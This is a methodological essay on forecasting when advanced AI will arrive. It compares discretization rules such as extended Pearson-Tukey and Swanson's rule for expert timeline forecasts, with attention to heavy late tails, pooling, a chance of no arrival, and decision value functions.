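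The survey closed about six months before the November update, and some of its short-range forecasts already looked slow. The experts' median forecast was that, by the end of 2026, the best AI system would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80 percent reliability. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This suggests the panel's early dates are too late, but it provides little evidence about the 20 percent beyond 2100.

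### One forecaster, two events

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects advanced AI to arrive later than Kokotajlo does. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. In an intelligence explosion, AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up the research further. Kokotajlo puts the same chance above 50 percent. In the conversation itself, Erdil gives 10 to 20 percent over the next three years. His median for full automation is 2040.

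These two numbers come from different distributions, so they aren't the P20 and P50 of a single one. AI could surpass every expert and still need years to take over the physical work that full automation includes, and it could reach full automation without an intelligence explosion.

Joining them would also give a very unreliable late tail. A lognormal through 20 percent at the end of 2028 and 50 percent in mid-2040 has its P90 around 2260. If the first figure were 10 percent, the P90 would fall around 2115 (own calculation). Erdil's own range for the chance of an early explosion would move the late branch by about 145 years, although neither percentage concerns the years after 2040.

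### Curves drawn through a few points

Many published arrival curves have a less visible form of this problem. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI asked thousands of AI researchers about future milestones. Each respondent gave three points, either the years by which a milestone had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being reached or the chances for three given years. The analysts then fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the respondents never saw these curves.

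The analysts used the gamma distribution, a right-skewed curve with two adjustable parameters, which can match two points exactly but usually not three. When the curve couldn't match all three, it often went through two and missed the other badly. In the worst cases, the missed point was always the 10 or 90 percent point. One respondent gave a 90 percent chance of arrival within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98 percent. A planner using that curve would put the chance of a longer wait at 0.02 percent instead of the respondent's 10 percent.

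Adamczewski attributes these failures to how the analysts measured fit. They minimized the squared difference in probability, which treats a miss from 90 to 95 percent the same as one from 50 to 55, even though the first halves the chance of a later arrival and the second cuts it by a tenth. Log loss penalizes errors near 0 and 100 percent more heavily and avoids the worst fits. Adamczewski prefers flexible curves that pass through all three points. Switching to them barely changed the group's combined curve, so the problem mainly affects anyone who builds branches from an individual's forecast.

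Even a curve that passes through every point leaves the tail open. The log-logistic distribution resembles the lognormal but has a heavier tail. One version has exactly the same P10, P50 and P90 as the example distribution (own calculations):

| Measure | Lognormal | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|
| P10, P50, P90 | 1.39, 5, 18.0 years | 1.39, 5, 18.0 years |
| P95 | 25.9 years | 27.8 years |
| P99 | 51 years | 73 years |
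| Mean | 8.24 years | 9.5 years |
| Variance | 117 | infinite |

The two cumulative distributions never differ by more than about 1.1 percentage points, so nobody could tell them apart with a survey of experts. Swanson's rule gives the same branches for both, and the late branch under extended Pearson-Tukey differs by only two years. But the share of variance that a rule preserves is defined for only one of the curves. When a forecast consists of three elicited dates, any claim about its variance depends partly on which curve the analyst chose.

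### Pooling several people's forecasts

A planner who wants one set of branches for a group must first combine its members' curves. The usual method is to average the members' probabilities of arrival by each year. Another is to take the median of those probabilities, which gives the same curve as taking the median of the members' dates at each probability. A third is to average the dates at each probability.

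Suppose three forecasters all have the shape of the example distribution, but with medians of 2, 5 and 50 years. The rules give these combined quantiles (own calculation):

| Rule | P10 | P50 | P90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 1.0 years | 6.5 years | 85 years |
| Median | 1.4 years | 5 years | 18 years |
| Average of dates | 5.3 years | 19 years | 68 years |

Averaging the probabilities keeps the disagreement in the result, so the combined curve is wider than any one person's. The median matches the middle forecaster exactly, however far away the other two are. In the August forecasts for an Automated Coder, the median at each of the three quantiles is Halstead's date, and Lifland's P90 could move from 2070 to 2200 without changing the median.

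Averaging dates lets the longest answers dominate. The 2023 survey asked in how many years there would be a 90 percent chance of machines outdoing humans at every task. The median answer was 50 years, while the mean was about 457,000. Adamczewski rejects averaging dates for this reason. A fourth rule, which takes the geometric mean of the odds, gives more weight to extreme opinions. It combines forecasts of 0.1 and 10 percent into 1 percent, where a plain average gives about 5. It fails on the survey data because many of the fitted curves reach practically 0 or 100 percent, and one such curve pulls the combined forecast toward the same extreme.

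Across the survey's milestones, the median rule gave later dates than averaging probabilities did at the start of the curve and earlier dates at the end, as the table above shows. The survey's original analysis averaged probabilities and put P20, P50 and P80 at 2031, 2047 and 2110 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and at 2051, 2110 and 2843 for machines that can do every occupation. Adamczewski combined both questions, used the median and got 2048, 2073 and 2103. This P80 is earlier than in either original curve, which would be impossible if the curves had been averaged.

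Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is the better rule, and chose it mainly because it gives the same result whether it is applied to probabilities or to dates. The choice should depend on what the branches are for. A planner who thinks any of the experts might be right needs the wide curve from averaged probabilities, since the median can leave out the view of a minority that expects arrival very early or very late. Such minorities were large in the 2023 survey, where a quarter of the experts gave less than a 1 percent chance of full automation by 2048 and another quarter gave more than 60 percent.

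The wording of the question can matter as much as the pooling rule. When the survey asked for the date with a 50 percent chance of machines outdoing humans at every task, the median answer was 20 years. When it asked other respondents for the chance of the same event within 20 years, the median answer was 30 percent, and they reached 50 percent only at 40 years. A middle branch placed at the 50 percent date would therefore be 20 years away under the first wording and 40 years away under the second.

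## What happens to the methods when the late tail is heavy

A late tail is heavy if it thins out more slowly than an exponential distribution's. Each extra decade removes the same share of an exponential's remaining probability, but a smaller and smaller share of a heavy tail's. Very late dates then have enough probability to dominate the mean, and in extreme cases they make it infinite.

### How heavy the August tails are

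The dates for an Automated Coder that Lifland and colleagues published on 16 August 2026 are enough to estimate a log-spread for each forecaster. In a lognormal distribution,

log-spread = ln(P90 wait / P50 wait) / 1.282

Lifland's median and P90 are 41 and 530 months after the forecast, a ratio of 12.9. Dividing the natural logarithm of that ratio, 2.56, by 1.28 (the 90th percentile of a standard normal) gives a log-spread of 2.0. The same formula with P50 and P10 gives an early-side estimate of the log-spread. The last two columns show how far each rule would miss the mean of a lognormal with the late-side log-spread (own calculations).

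| Forecaster | Log-spread, early side | Log-spread, late side | Extended Pearson-Tukey: error in mean | Swanson's rule: error in mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 0.9 | 0.8 | −1% | −3% |
| Halstead | 1.4 | 1.8 | −16% | −31% |
| Lifland | 1.1 | 2.0 | −24% | −41% |

All three have since moved their dates earlier, as Lifland and colleagues reported in November, so the table illustrates shapes and not current views.

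Hammond and Bickel's grid stops at a log-spread of about 0.5, so all three forecasts lie outside it. Halstead's and Lifland's also lie beyond 1.5, the highest value that Keefer and Bodily tried. But Bickel and colleagues plotted the errors of Swanson's rule for lognormals whose P90 is up to 15 times the median, a range that covers all three forecasts. At the top of that range, the rule understates the mean by about 45 percent and the variance by almost 100 percent.

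No single lognormal fits Lifland's three dates. A curve through his median with a log-spread of 2.0 would give a 24 percent chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027, whereas he gave 10 percent. With a log-spread of 1.1, the curve's P90 would fall in 2040, thirty years before his (own calculations).

Halstead's tail gets heavier further out. Measured from his median, his 60 percent date (January 2030) implies a log-spread of 1.4, his 80 percent date (January 2035) 1.5, and his P90 (January 2050) 1.8. A lognormal would give the same log-spread at all three dates. Between January 2035 and January 2050, the wait becomes 2.8 times as long, while the chance of a later arrival only halves, from 20 to 10 percent. If that pattern continued, his P95 would fall in 2091, whereas the lognormal through his median and P90 puts it in 2071 (own calculations). Extended Pearson-Tukey places its late branch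 at the P95, so that branch would move by 20 years depending on which curve the planner drew beyond the last published date.

In reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project gave one reason for heavy late tails. It projects that computing power and the human workforce will grow more slowly in later years, so the same uncertainty about how much progress is still needed spreads over more years. The group added that it might become less confident about the date if arrival began to look further away. A planner who moves a set of branches later after a slow year may therefore also have to widen them.

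### Three branches at a log-spread of 2

Lifland's late side is close to the heavy-tailed version of the example distribution, which keeps the median of 5 years but has a log-spread of 2. Its P10 is less than five months away and its P90 is 65 years away. The true mean is 5 × exp(2), or 36.9 years. The rules give:

- Extended Pearson-Tukey: 0.185 × 0.19 + 0.630 × 5 + 0.185 × 134.2 = 28.0 years
- Swanson's rule: 0.3 × 0.39 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.3 × 64.9 = 21.6 years
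- 25-50-25: 0.25 × 0.39 + 0.50 × 5 + 0.25 × 64.9 = 18.8 years
- Equal-thirds method: (0.72 + 5 + 34.6) / 3 = 13.4 years

Hammond and Bickel found that the fixed rules tend to understate both the mean and the variance when at least one tail is unbounded. The understatement becomes severe at this log-spread because most of the mean comes from dates later than any branch. The table shows how much of the mean comes from dates after each tree's last date, and compares that last date with the average of the dates it represents (own calculations).

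| Method | Late branch | Share of the true mean from later dates | Dates the late branch represents | Average of those dates | Error in mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended Pearson-Tukey | 134 years | 64% | Latest 18.5%, from 30 years | 173 years | −24% |
| Swanson's rule | 65 years | 76% | Latest 30%, from 14 years | 115 years | −42% |
| 25-50-25 | 65 years | 76% | Latest 25%, from 19 years | 134 years | −49% |
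| Equal-thirds method | 35 years | 85% | Latest third, from 12 years | 104 years | −64% |

With a log-spread of 1, Swanson's late branch was at 18.0 years and the dates it represented averaged 18.8, so the mean was nearly right. Here the late branch is 50 years earlier than the average of the dates it represents. The 25-50-25 rule uses the same late date but gives it less weight, and the equal-thirds method's latest branch comes before the dates that contribute most of the mean.

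The true distribution has a standard deviation of 270 years. Extended Pearson-Tukey keeps only 3.5 percent of the variance, and Swanson's rule keeps about 1 percent (own calculation).

Bracket means still match the mean exactly. With weights of 25, 50 and 25 percent, the late branch moves from 65 to 134 years away, but that date depends on a part of the tail that forecasters have probably not thought about. The latest 1 percent of arrival dates, all more than 524 years away, account for 37 percent of the true mean (own calculation), so a planner who matches the mean is relying partly on an assumption about the 26th century and later.

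### A forecast with no mean

If the pattern in Halstead's last two dates continued forever, the mean wait would be infinite. The mean wait is the area under the curve showing the chance of still waiting after each number of years. In this pattern, the curve falls by half each time the wait becomes 2.8 times as long. Each stretch of the tail is therefore 2.8 times as long and half as high as the one before, so its area is 1.4 times as large, and the total area grows without limit.

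The arrival-date distribution also has such a tail if researchers have tried to build advanced AI for 70 years without success, the yearly chance of success is constant but unknown, and every value of that chance seemed equally plausible at the start.

1. If the rate is r, the chance of 70 years without success is exp(−70r).
2. After those 70 years, the probability density of each rate is therefore 70 × exp(−70r), which favours low rates.
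3. At rate r, the chance of waiting more than t further years is exp(−rt).
4. Averaging over all rates gives

chance of waiting more than t further years = ∫ 70 exp(−70r) exp(−rt) dr = 70 / (70 + t)

Setting this to 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 gives a P10 of 7.8 years, a P50 of 70 and a P90 of 630. The three dates look like any other forecast's, and Swanson's rule turns them into a mean:

0.3 × 7.8 + 0.4 × 70 + 0.3 × 630 = 219 years

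Extended Pearson-Tukey, with outer points at 3.7 and 1,330 years, gives a mean of 291 years. Neither figure is a valid estimate, because the distribution has no finite mean. If the arrival rate is r per year, the average wait is 1/r years. After 70 years of failure, rates close to zero are still plausible enough to make the overall average infinite.

The planner can see this by counting every wait longer than some cap as equal to the cap. The mean is then 70 × ln(1 + cap/70), which is 62 years with a cap of 100 years, 191 with a cap of 1,000, and 348 with a cap of 10,000. Once the cap is large, each tenfold increase adds about 161 years. Swanson's rule gives 219 years, which is the correct mean for a cap of about 1,500 years, and extended Pearson-Tukey gives 291, which is correct for a cap of about 4,400 (own calculations). Nobody chose those caps, and the planner can't tell from the rules'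 output what they are. Simulation doesn't help either, since the average tends to rise with more draws.

This toy model treats AI research as 70 years of identical attempts and leaves out everything known about recent progress, so it gives only a 1.4 percent chance of arrival in the next year. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, is the main historical example of such reasoning about AI. Davidson chose his starting assumptions by comparing AI with other ambitious research goals, instead of treating all rates as equally likely.

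Giving the toy model even a little weight makes the mean infinite. Suppose a planner gives the example distribution with log-spread 1 a weight of 95 percent and the toy model 5 percent. P90 rises from 18.0 to 22.6 years, and Swanson's estimate of the mean rises from 7.8 to 9.3 years, but the true mean goes from 8.24 years to infinity (own calculation).

When the mean date is infinite, methods that use moments fail visibly, because the last bracket has no finite mean at which to put a branch and quadrature has no finite moments to match. The fixed rules and bracket medians still produce branches, which can serve as scenarios but shouldn't be used to compute a mean date. A plan's expected value may still be finite, for example if the value is the same for all arrival dates after some year.

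### When AI may never arrive

A forecast can also assign some probability to AI never arriving. The cumulative distribution then levels off below 100 percent, and the quantiles above that level do not exist.

Extended Pearson-Tukey needs a P95, so the chance of no arrival must be below 5 percent. The limit is 10 percent for Swanson's rule and 25-50-25, and 16.7 percent for the equal-thirds method. The LEAP panel's 20 percent exceeds all three limits, unless the planner assigns part of it to dates after 2100.

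The rules become unreliable well before they fail. The table uses the example distribution with log-spread 1, with a chance of no arrival added and the other probabilities scaled down (own calculations).

| Chance of no arrival | P50 | P90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 years | 18 years |
| 5% | 5.3 years | 25 years |
| 9% | 5.7 years | 49 years |
| 9.9% | 5.7 years | 106 years |
| 10% | 5.8 years | none |

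Going from 5 to 9 percent puts Swanson's late branch nearly twice as far in the future but hardly moves the middle branch. Few people could say which of the two percentages they believe.

Quadrature on the scale of years needs finite moments, so even a tiny chance that AI never arrives rules it out. A simulation can hide this problem if it stops at a fixed final year and records no date for runs in which AI has not yet arrived. An analyst who averages the recorded dates then unintentionally drops those runs.

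The chance of no arrival depends heavily on which milestone counts as arrival. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that AI takes over a growing share of AI research but never all of it, which is one of several deliberately conservative assumptions. From the same model runs, a planner gets a date around 2032 if arrival means 99 percent automation, but a 100 percent chance of no arrival if it means complete automation. The difference may matter little in practice, because when automated tasks are much faster than manual ones, the model's speed-up is 1 / (1 − share automated), which is already a factor of 100 at 99 percent.

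The AI Futures Project's model makes the opposite assumption about coding. According to METR, the model's share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve that by default levels off at 105 percent, so it passes 100 percent at some level of capability. Lifland and colleagues explain that a ceiling of exactly 100 percent would always leave some important coding tasks that humans do better, which they consider unrealistic. Their older method predicts an Automated Coder from the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and they say it is unclear whether any finite length corresponds to that milestone. A planner should therefore check whether a forecast's chance of no arrival comes from a belief about the world or from the modeller's choice of curve.

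### Working in logarithms

Bickel and colleagues recommend applying a rule to the logarithm and converting the result with the lognormal formulas. This works well even with a heavy tail, as long as the distribution really is lognormal. With a log-spread of 2, Swanson's rule applied this way gives a mean of 35.9 years, against a true mean of 36.9 (own calculation). Applied directly, it gave 21.6.

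The remedy is much less accurate for Lifland's forecast. Applying Swanson's rule to the logarithms of his three waits (10, 41 and 530 months) and then using the lognormal formula gives a mean of 16 years, only about a year more than the 15 from applying the rule directly. A curve that passes through all three dates, made of half a lognormal with log-spread 1.1 before the median and half of one with log-spread 2.0 after it, has a mean of 25 years. All the means are own calculations.

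For the toy model, the same procedure gives a mean of 298 years, which is as meaningless as the 219 years from the direct rule. The lognormal formula always returns a finite number, even when the true mean is infinite.

Logarithms are more useful for choosing branches. In the toy model, quadrature has no solution on the scale of years, but it has one on the log scale because the logarithm of the wait has finite moments. The branches are at 1.7, 70 and 2,880 years, with weights of 0.12, 0.76 and 0.12 (own calculation). The planner must still remove any probability that AI never arrives first, because the logarithm of an infinite wait is also infinite.

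### Stopping at a horizon

A planner can also stop the forecast at a stated year, in one of two ways that give different answers. The first drops all later dates and scales up the remaining probabilities, which makes the forecast conditional on arrival by that year. The second keeps the later probability but assigns all of it to the stated year. The table applies both to the heavy-tailed example distribution (own calculations).

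| Horizon | Chance of later arrival | Mean if later dates are dropped | Mean if later dates count as the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 36.9 years | 36.9 years |
| 100 years | 6.7% | 12.2 years | 18.1 years |
| 50 years | 12.5% | 8.4 years | 13.6 years |

With a finite horizon, every moment is finite and all the methods work again. But the mean then depends more on the horizon than on anything the forecaster said, so a planner who reports the mean must report the horizon too.

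Dropping the later dates also makes arrival look more likely by every date before the horizon. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute reports the LEAP panel's years conditional on arrival before 2100, which raises the panel's 20 percent chance of arrival by 2039 to 25 percent. In the toy model, a horizon of 100 years would discard 41 percent of the forecast's probability.

Truncation can also make a rule look better than it is. With a log-spread of 2, Rose's cut of the top 1 percent removes all waits over 524 years and reduces the error in the mean under Swanson's rule from 42 to 16 percent. The error shrinks mainly because the true mean falls from 36.9 to 23.4 years, while the rule's estimate only moves from 21.6 to 19.7 (own calculations). This is an improvement only if the planner has reason to think the discarded dates are impossible or irrelevant.

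Halstead had such a reason when he adjusted the model's gap between an Automated Coder and AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The model omits the automation of hardware research, which he thinks would make a gap of five years or more quite unlikely. As Lifland and colleagues describe, he gave each simulated run a maximum gap of two years, five years, ten years or no maximum, all equally likely. This cuts the chance of a gap longer than ten years to a quarter of the model's original figure (own calculation). Drawing the cap at random suits a planner who doubts the far tail but cannot say when it should end. The mean may still be infinite, because a quarter of the runs keep their original tail.

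### Giving the open end its own branch

The third remedy keeps the late probability without giving it a date. The planner separates everything beyond the horizon, including no arrival, before applying any of the methods:

1. Choose a horizon, and find the chance that AI has not arrived by then. This is the weight of an open-ended last branch.
2. Divide the cumulative distribution before the horizon by the chance of arrival by then, so that it reaches 100 percent at the horizon.
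3. Apply a discretization method to this shorter distribution.
4. Multiply the resulting weights by the chance of arrival by the horizon.

For the heavy-tailed example distribution with a horizon of 50 years, the last branch has a weight of 0.125. Among arrivals within 50 years, P5, P50 and P95 are 0.16, 3.7 and 34 years. With extended Pearson-Tukey, the complete tree is as follows (own calculation):

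| Branch | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.16 years | 0.185 × 0.875 = 0.162 |
| 3.7 years | 0.630 × 0.875 = 0.551 |
| 34 years | 0.185 × 0.875 = 0.162 |
| Not within 50 years | 0.125 |

With extended Pearson-Tukey, the three dated branches have a mean of 8.6 years, against a true mean of 8.4 for arrivals within the horizon. Swanson's rule gives 9.0. The errors are 3 and 7 percent, down from 24 and 42 percent for the whole distribution. Both rules now overstate the mean slightly, because the shorter distribution stops abruptly at 50 years instead of thinning out. The variance of the dated part is 27 percent too high with extended Pearson-Tukey and 8 percent too low with Swanson's rule (own calculations). This reverses their usual ranking, but both errors are far smaller than the loss of 96 percent or more of the variance for the whole distribution.

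The LEAP figures suit this remedy, because the panel answered the two questions separately. The median expert gave AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving before 2100, so the open-ended branch gets 20 percent. The panel's conditional years for 25, 50 and 75 percent divide the remaining 80 percent into quarters, and each quarter is 0.80 × 25 percent, or 20 percent. The result is five equally likely brackets (own calculation):

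| Bracket | Weight | Date of the branch |
|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 20% | about 2033 |
| 2039 to 2050 | 20% | about 2044 |
| 2050 to 2065 | 20% | about 2057 |
| 2065 to 2100 | 20% | about 2082 |
| After 2100, or never | 20% | none |

Each date is the median of its bracket, assuming that probability is spread evenly within the bracket and that the first bracket starts at the spring 2026 survey. The fourth date is the least certain, because probability density usually falls over so long a period. Interpolating on the logarithm of the wait gives about 2080 instead.

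The five weights happen to be equal because the panel gave an 80 percent chance of arrival before 2100 and the published quartiles divide that into four brackets of 20 percent, which leaves 20 percent for the last one. If the panel had given a 70 percent chance, the same four dated brackets would have 17.5 percent each and the last one 30 percent. Disagreement about whether AGI will ever arrive therefore changes the weights but not the dates. With a three-point rule on the whole distribution, the same disagreement would move the late branch by decades or remove it.

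The remedy uses up one branch, and the last branch combines several outcomes: arrival in 2105, a permanent ban, and a threshold that AI never reaches. Because this survey asked when a majority of panelists would agree that AGI exists, the branch also includes AGI that exists but that most panelists refuse to recognize. A writer can still give the branch a definite story by describing a world without AGI in 2100, which fits every case except unrecognized AGI.

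Such a tree has no mean arrival date. The planner can report the median, about 2057, and the 20 percent probability left for the last, open-ended branch, but must judge separately what a plan is worth in that branch. That judgement can determine most of the result. If the monitoring office that gains one member of staff a year opened at the time of the survey, it would use about 2,700 staff-years by 2100 in the open-ended branch. Even if the planner counts nothing after 2100, that branch accounts for 55 percent of the expected total of about 990 staff-years (own calculation). Without a closing date, the expected total would be infinite.

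## Choosing a method by the decision it serves

A planner choosing between actions needs the expected value of each one, which is its value at every possible arrival date, averaged using the forecast's probabilities. Few decisions depend on the mean arrival date. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends considering both how likely each timeline is and its *leverage*, meaning how much a given amount of resources would achieve in it, but the post compares only leverage. Leverage at each arrival date is a value function. The post's conclusion depends on which problem a person works on, so two planners with the same forecast may need different branches.

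### The argument for matching moments

Bickel and colleagues take their argument for matching moments from James Smith's *Moment methods for decision analysis*. If a polynomial in T, the years until arrival, closely approximates the value function, a tree that matches the averages of T, T² and so on will give approximately the right expected value.

The argument is strongest when value changes smoothly with the date and has no upper limit. The monitoring office's staff-years, t²/2, are already a polynomial, so three-point Gaussian quadrature gives their exact expected total under the example distribution with log-spread 1. Extended Pearson-Tukey understated that total by 24 percent. Quadrature's branches would make poor scenarios, but that doesn't matter here. Quadrature is the right method for a cost that keeps growing until AI arrives, as long as the moments it uses are finite and the planner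 trusts the tail that produces them.

Many plans instead have a value function with a step or a cap. A project may be worthless unless it finishes before AI arrives, or its benefits may stop growing after some years. A non-constant polynomial eventually rises or falls without limit, so it cannot stay close to a function that levels off. The approximation is worst at very late dates, which contribute most to the higher moments of a heavy-tailed forecast.

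Matching every moment may not be enough when the forecast is lognormal and the value function has a step, although Miller and Rice (1983) write that quadrature can reduce the error to any desired level. Multiplying the example distribution's density by 1 + sin(2π × ln(t/5)) leaves every moment (the average of each whole-number power of T) unchanged but lowers the chance of arrival within five years from 50 to 43 percent (own calculation). A method that uses only the moments would give both forecasts the same branches.

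### Projects that must finish before AI arrives

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues that many plans should pay off before AI transforms the world, because those that pay off later are likely to be seriously disrupted. He gives the example of a book that needs about five years to be written, to be published and to have an effect. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 20 percent, so the book keeps about 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have. This calculation treats the book's value as a step function, with full value if AI arrives after the five years and none if it arrives before.

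The expected value of such a project is its full value multiplied by the chance that AI arrives after the deadline. A tree estimates that chance by adding the weights of the branches after the deadline, so the estimate is the same for every deadline between the early and middle branches. It is 81.5 percent for extended Pearson-Tukey, 75 percent for 25-50-25, 70 percent for Swanson's rule and 66.7 percent for the equal-thirds method.

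For Ord's book, extended Pearson-Tukey is almost exactly right and the equal-thirds method is 13 percentage points too low. But a project due to finish just before Ord's median date of 2038 has a 50 percent chance of being in time, and extended Pearson-Tukey gives it 81.5 percent. If a delay of a few days pushes the project past the median, the method's estimate drops to 18.5 percent, although the true chance has hardly changed.

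The largest possible error is the gap between tree and distribution that Keefer and Bodily calculated, and it is the same for every continuous forecast. Between two branch dates, the tree's chance of arrival by a given date stays constant while the forecast's chance keeps rising, so the error peaks just before or just after a branch date. The table gives the error at each of these points in percentage points (own calculations). The late half of each tree mirrors the early half.

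| Method | Just before early date | Just after early date | Just before middle date | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-thirds method | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Swanson's rule | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 25-50-25 | 10 | 15 | 25 | 25 |
| Extended Pearson-Tukey | 5 | 13.5 | 31.5 | 31.5 |

With three branches, the tree's chance of arrival by some date must be wrong by at least 16.7 percentage points. At each branch date, that chance jumps by the branch's weight, while the true chance does not jump. The tree must therefore be wrong by at least half the weight just before or just after the jump. At least one of the three branches must have a weight of a third or more, so the largest error is at least a sixth. *Best finite approximations of Benford's Law* (Berger and Xu, 2018) proves that with n branches, the smallest achievable maximum error is 1/(2n), and that only equally weighted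 bracket medians achieve it.

Berger and Xu also show how to find the best weights when the dates are fixed. For a deadline between P10 and P50, the true chance of arrival is between 10 and 50 percent, so the best constant estimate is 30 percent, which is wrong by at most 20 points. P10 should therefore get a weight of 0.3, as should P90 by symmetry. These are the weights in Swanson's rule. For P5, P50 and P95, the same reasoning gives weights of 0.275, 0.45 and 0.275 and a maximum error of 22.5 points (own calculation). Extended Pearson-Tukey instead puts 0.63 on the middle date, which helps it match the variance but makes it least accurate for deadlines near the median.

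The ranking also holds on average. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any quantile of the forecast, the average error is 8.3 percentage points for the equal-thirds method, 9.0 for Swanson's rule, 9.5 for 25-50-25 and 12.0 for extended Pearson-Tukey (own calculation). The differences are small, and the book shows that the ranking can reverse for a particular deadline.

The result changes if the forecast includes a chance that AI never arrives, because "never" is a single outcome with its own probability. Suppose that probability is 20 percent and the planner gives it a separate branch. If three equally weighted bracket medians represent the other 80 percent, the maximum error is 0.80 × 16.7, or 13.3 points. A different set of four branches would reduce the error to 11.4 points, but only by giving "never" a weight of 31 percent instead of 20 (own calculations), which few planners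 would accept.

Matching moments gives no comparable protection, which is why Bickel and colleagues warn against reading threshold probabilities from such a tree. For the example distribution, quadrature places the first branch at 6.1 years. Just before that date, the continuous distribution gives a 58 percent chance that AI has arrived, while the tree gives zero (own calculation).

*Generalized Chebychev Inequalities* describes how to calculate bounds on a probability from limited information about the distribution. If a planner knows only that the mean is 8.24 years and the variance is 117, the chance of waiting more than five years could be from 8 to 100 percent. If the planner instead knows that P10 is 1.39 years and P50 is 5 years, the chance of waiting more than three years must be between 50 and 90 percent (own calculations). Quantiles are more useful here because each one gives the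 probability of arrival by a particular deadline.

When a simulation has produced a long list of dates, an algorithm can choose the few that minimize the largest threshold error. Cohen, Weiss and Fried (2018) give one in *An optimal approximation of discrete random variables*, where they describe the measure as closeness in terms of deadlines. They tested the algorithm on plans with 10 to 47 tasks, using it repeatedly to shorten the list of possible finishing times. With ten points allowed per task, the estimated chance of meeting a deadline was wrong by less than one percentage point. Ten points is far more detail than a set of scenarios can have, but a timelines model that adds up several uncertain steps could use the algorithm this way.

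Cohen and colleagues also describe earlier work that allowed errors in only one direction, for planners who can accept overstating the risk of missing a deadline but not understating it. A planner using three equal brackets can do this by placing each branch at the start of its bracket. The tree then never understates the chance that AI has arrived by any given date, but its largest error doubles to 33.3 percentage points (own calculation).

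A planner who needs only the chance of meeting one deadline can read it from the cumulative distribution without using branches. Threshold errors matter when the branches must also represent other uncertainties or later choices.

### Benefits that stop growing

Suppose an inspection scheme produces one unit of benefit for each year before AI arrives, but its equipment lasts only 20 years. The scheme is worth T units if AI arrives after T years, up to a maximum of 20. Under the heavy-tailed example distribution, with a median of 5 years and a log-spread of 2, arrivals within 20 years contribute 3.53 units to the expected value. The other 24.4 percent of the probability contributes 20 units per arrival:

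3.53 + 0.244 × 20 = 8.42 units

In each tree, the late branch comes after year 20 and therefore counts as 20:

- Equal-thirds method: (0.72 + 5 + 20) / 3 = 8.57
- Swanson's rule: 0.3 × 0.39 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.3 × 20 = 8.12
- 25-50-25: 0.25 × 0.39 + 0.50 × 5 + 0.25 × 20 = 7.60
- Extended Pearson-Tukey: 0.185 × 0.19 + 0.630 × 5 + 0.185 × 20 = 6.88

Extended Pearson-Tukey came closest to the mean of this distribution without the cap but was furthest from it with the cap. The reverse was true of the equal-thirds method. Swanson's rule came closer to the mean than 25-50-25 in both cases.

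The scheme earns one unit in each year that AI has not yet arrived, so its expected value is the sum of the probabilities, for each of the 20 years, that AI has not yet arrived. A capped project is therefore like a series of small projects, each with its own deadline. Splitting the total at the median shows where each tree's error arises (own calculations, rounded).

| Method | Years 0 to 5 | Years 5 to 20 | Total |
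|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | 3.34 | 5.07 | 8.42 |
| Equal-thirds method | 3.57 | 5.00 | 8.57 |
| Swanson's rule | 3.62 | 4.50 | 8.12 |
| 25-50-25 | 3.85 | 3.75 | 7.60 |
| Extended Pearson-Tukey | 4.11 | 2.78 | 6.88 |

Between years 5 and 20, the true chance that AI has not yet arrived falls from 50 to 24 percent and averages 34 percent. The equal-thirds tree puts it at 33 percent throughout, which is too low at first and too high later, so the errors nearly cancel. Extended Pearson-Tukey puts it at 18.5 percent, which is too low in every year. Without a cap, the late branch's 134-year wait makes up for much of its small weight, but the cap counts that wait as only 20 years.

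But the cancellation depends on where the cap is. The table shows each method's error for the same distribution with the cap in other places (own calculations).

| Cap | True value | Equal-thirds method | Swanson's rule | 25-50-25 | Extended Pearson-Tukey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5.5 | −4% | −6% | −7% | −8% |
| 20 years | 8.4 | +2% | −4% | −10% | −18% |
| 30 years | 10.5 | +13% | +6% | −4% | −17% |
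| 60 years | 14.7 | −9% | +37% | +20% | −3% |
| None | 36.9 | −64% | −42% | −49% | −24% |

Extended Pearson-Tukey is best with no cap or a 60-year cap, but 25-50-25 is best with a 30-year cap. A planner who always uses the equal-thirds method for capped benefits would therefore sometimes choose badly. The ranking of methods for the uncapped mean is not a reliable guide to their ranking under a cap either.

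The largest threshold error does guarantee a limit on the error in an action's expected value. If the action's value only rises with delay, and by at most M in total, that limit is M times the largest threshold error. For the inspection scheme, M is 20 units, so the limit is 3.3 units for the equal-thirds method and 6.3 for extended Pearson-Tukey (own calculation). The actual errors were 0.16 and 1.53. The limit applies to steps as well as caps, and it holds even if the mean arrival date is infinite. Similarly, *Discrete approximations of continuous probability distributions obtained by minimizing Cramér-von Mises-type distances* develops methods that match the cumulative distribution, and says their main advantage is that they work for most continuous distributions, including those without finite moments.

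### A choice between two options

Suppose a funder can pay for either the inspection scheme, with its 20-year cap, or a project that is sure to produce 7.5 units whenever AI arrives. The scheme is worth 8.42 units on average, so a funder who wants the highest expected benefit should choose it. Extended Pearson-Tukey gives an estimate of only 6.88 units for the scheme, so a funder relying on it would choose the sure project and give up 0.92 units of expected benefit. With any of the other three methods, the funder would choose the scheme.

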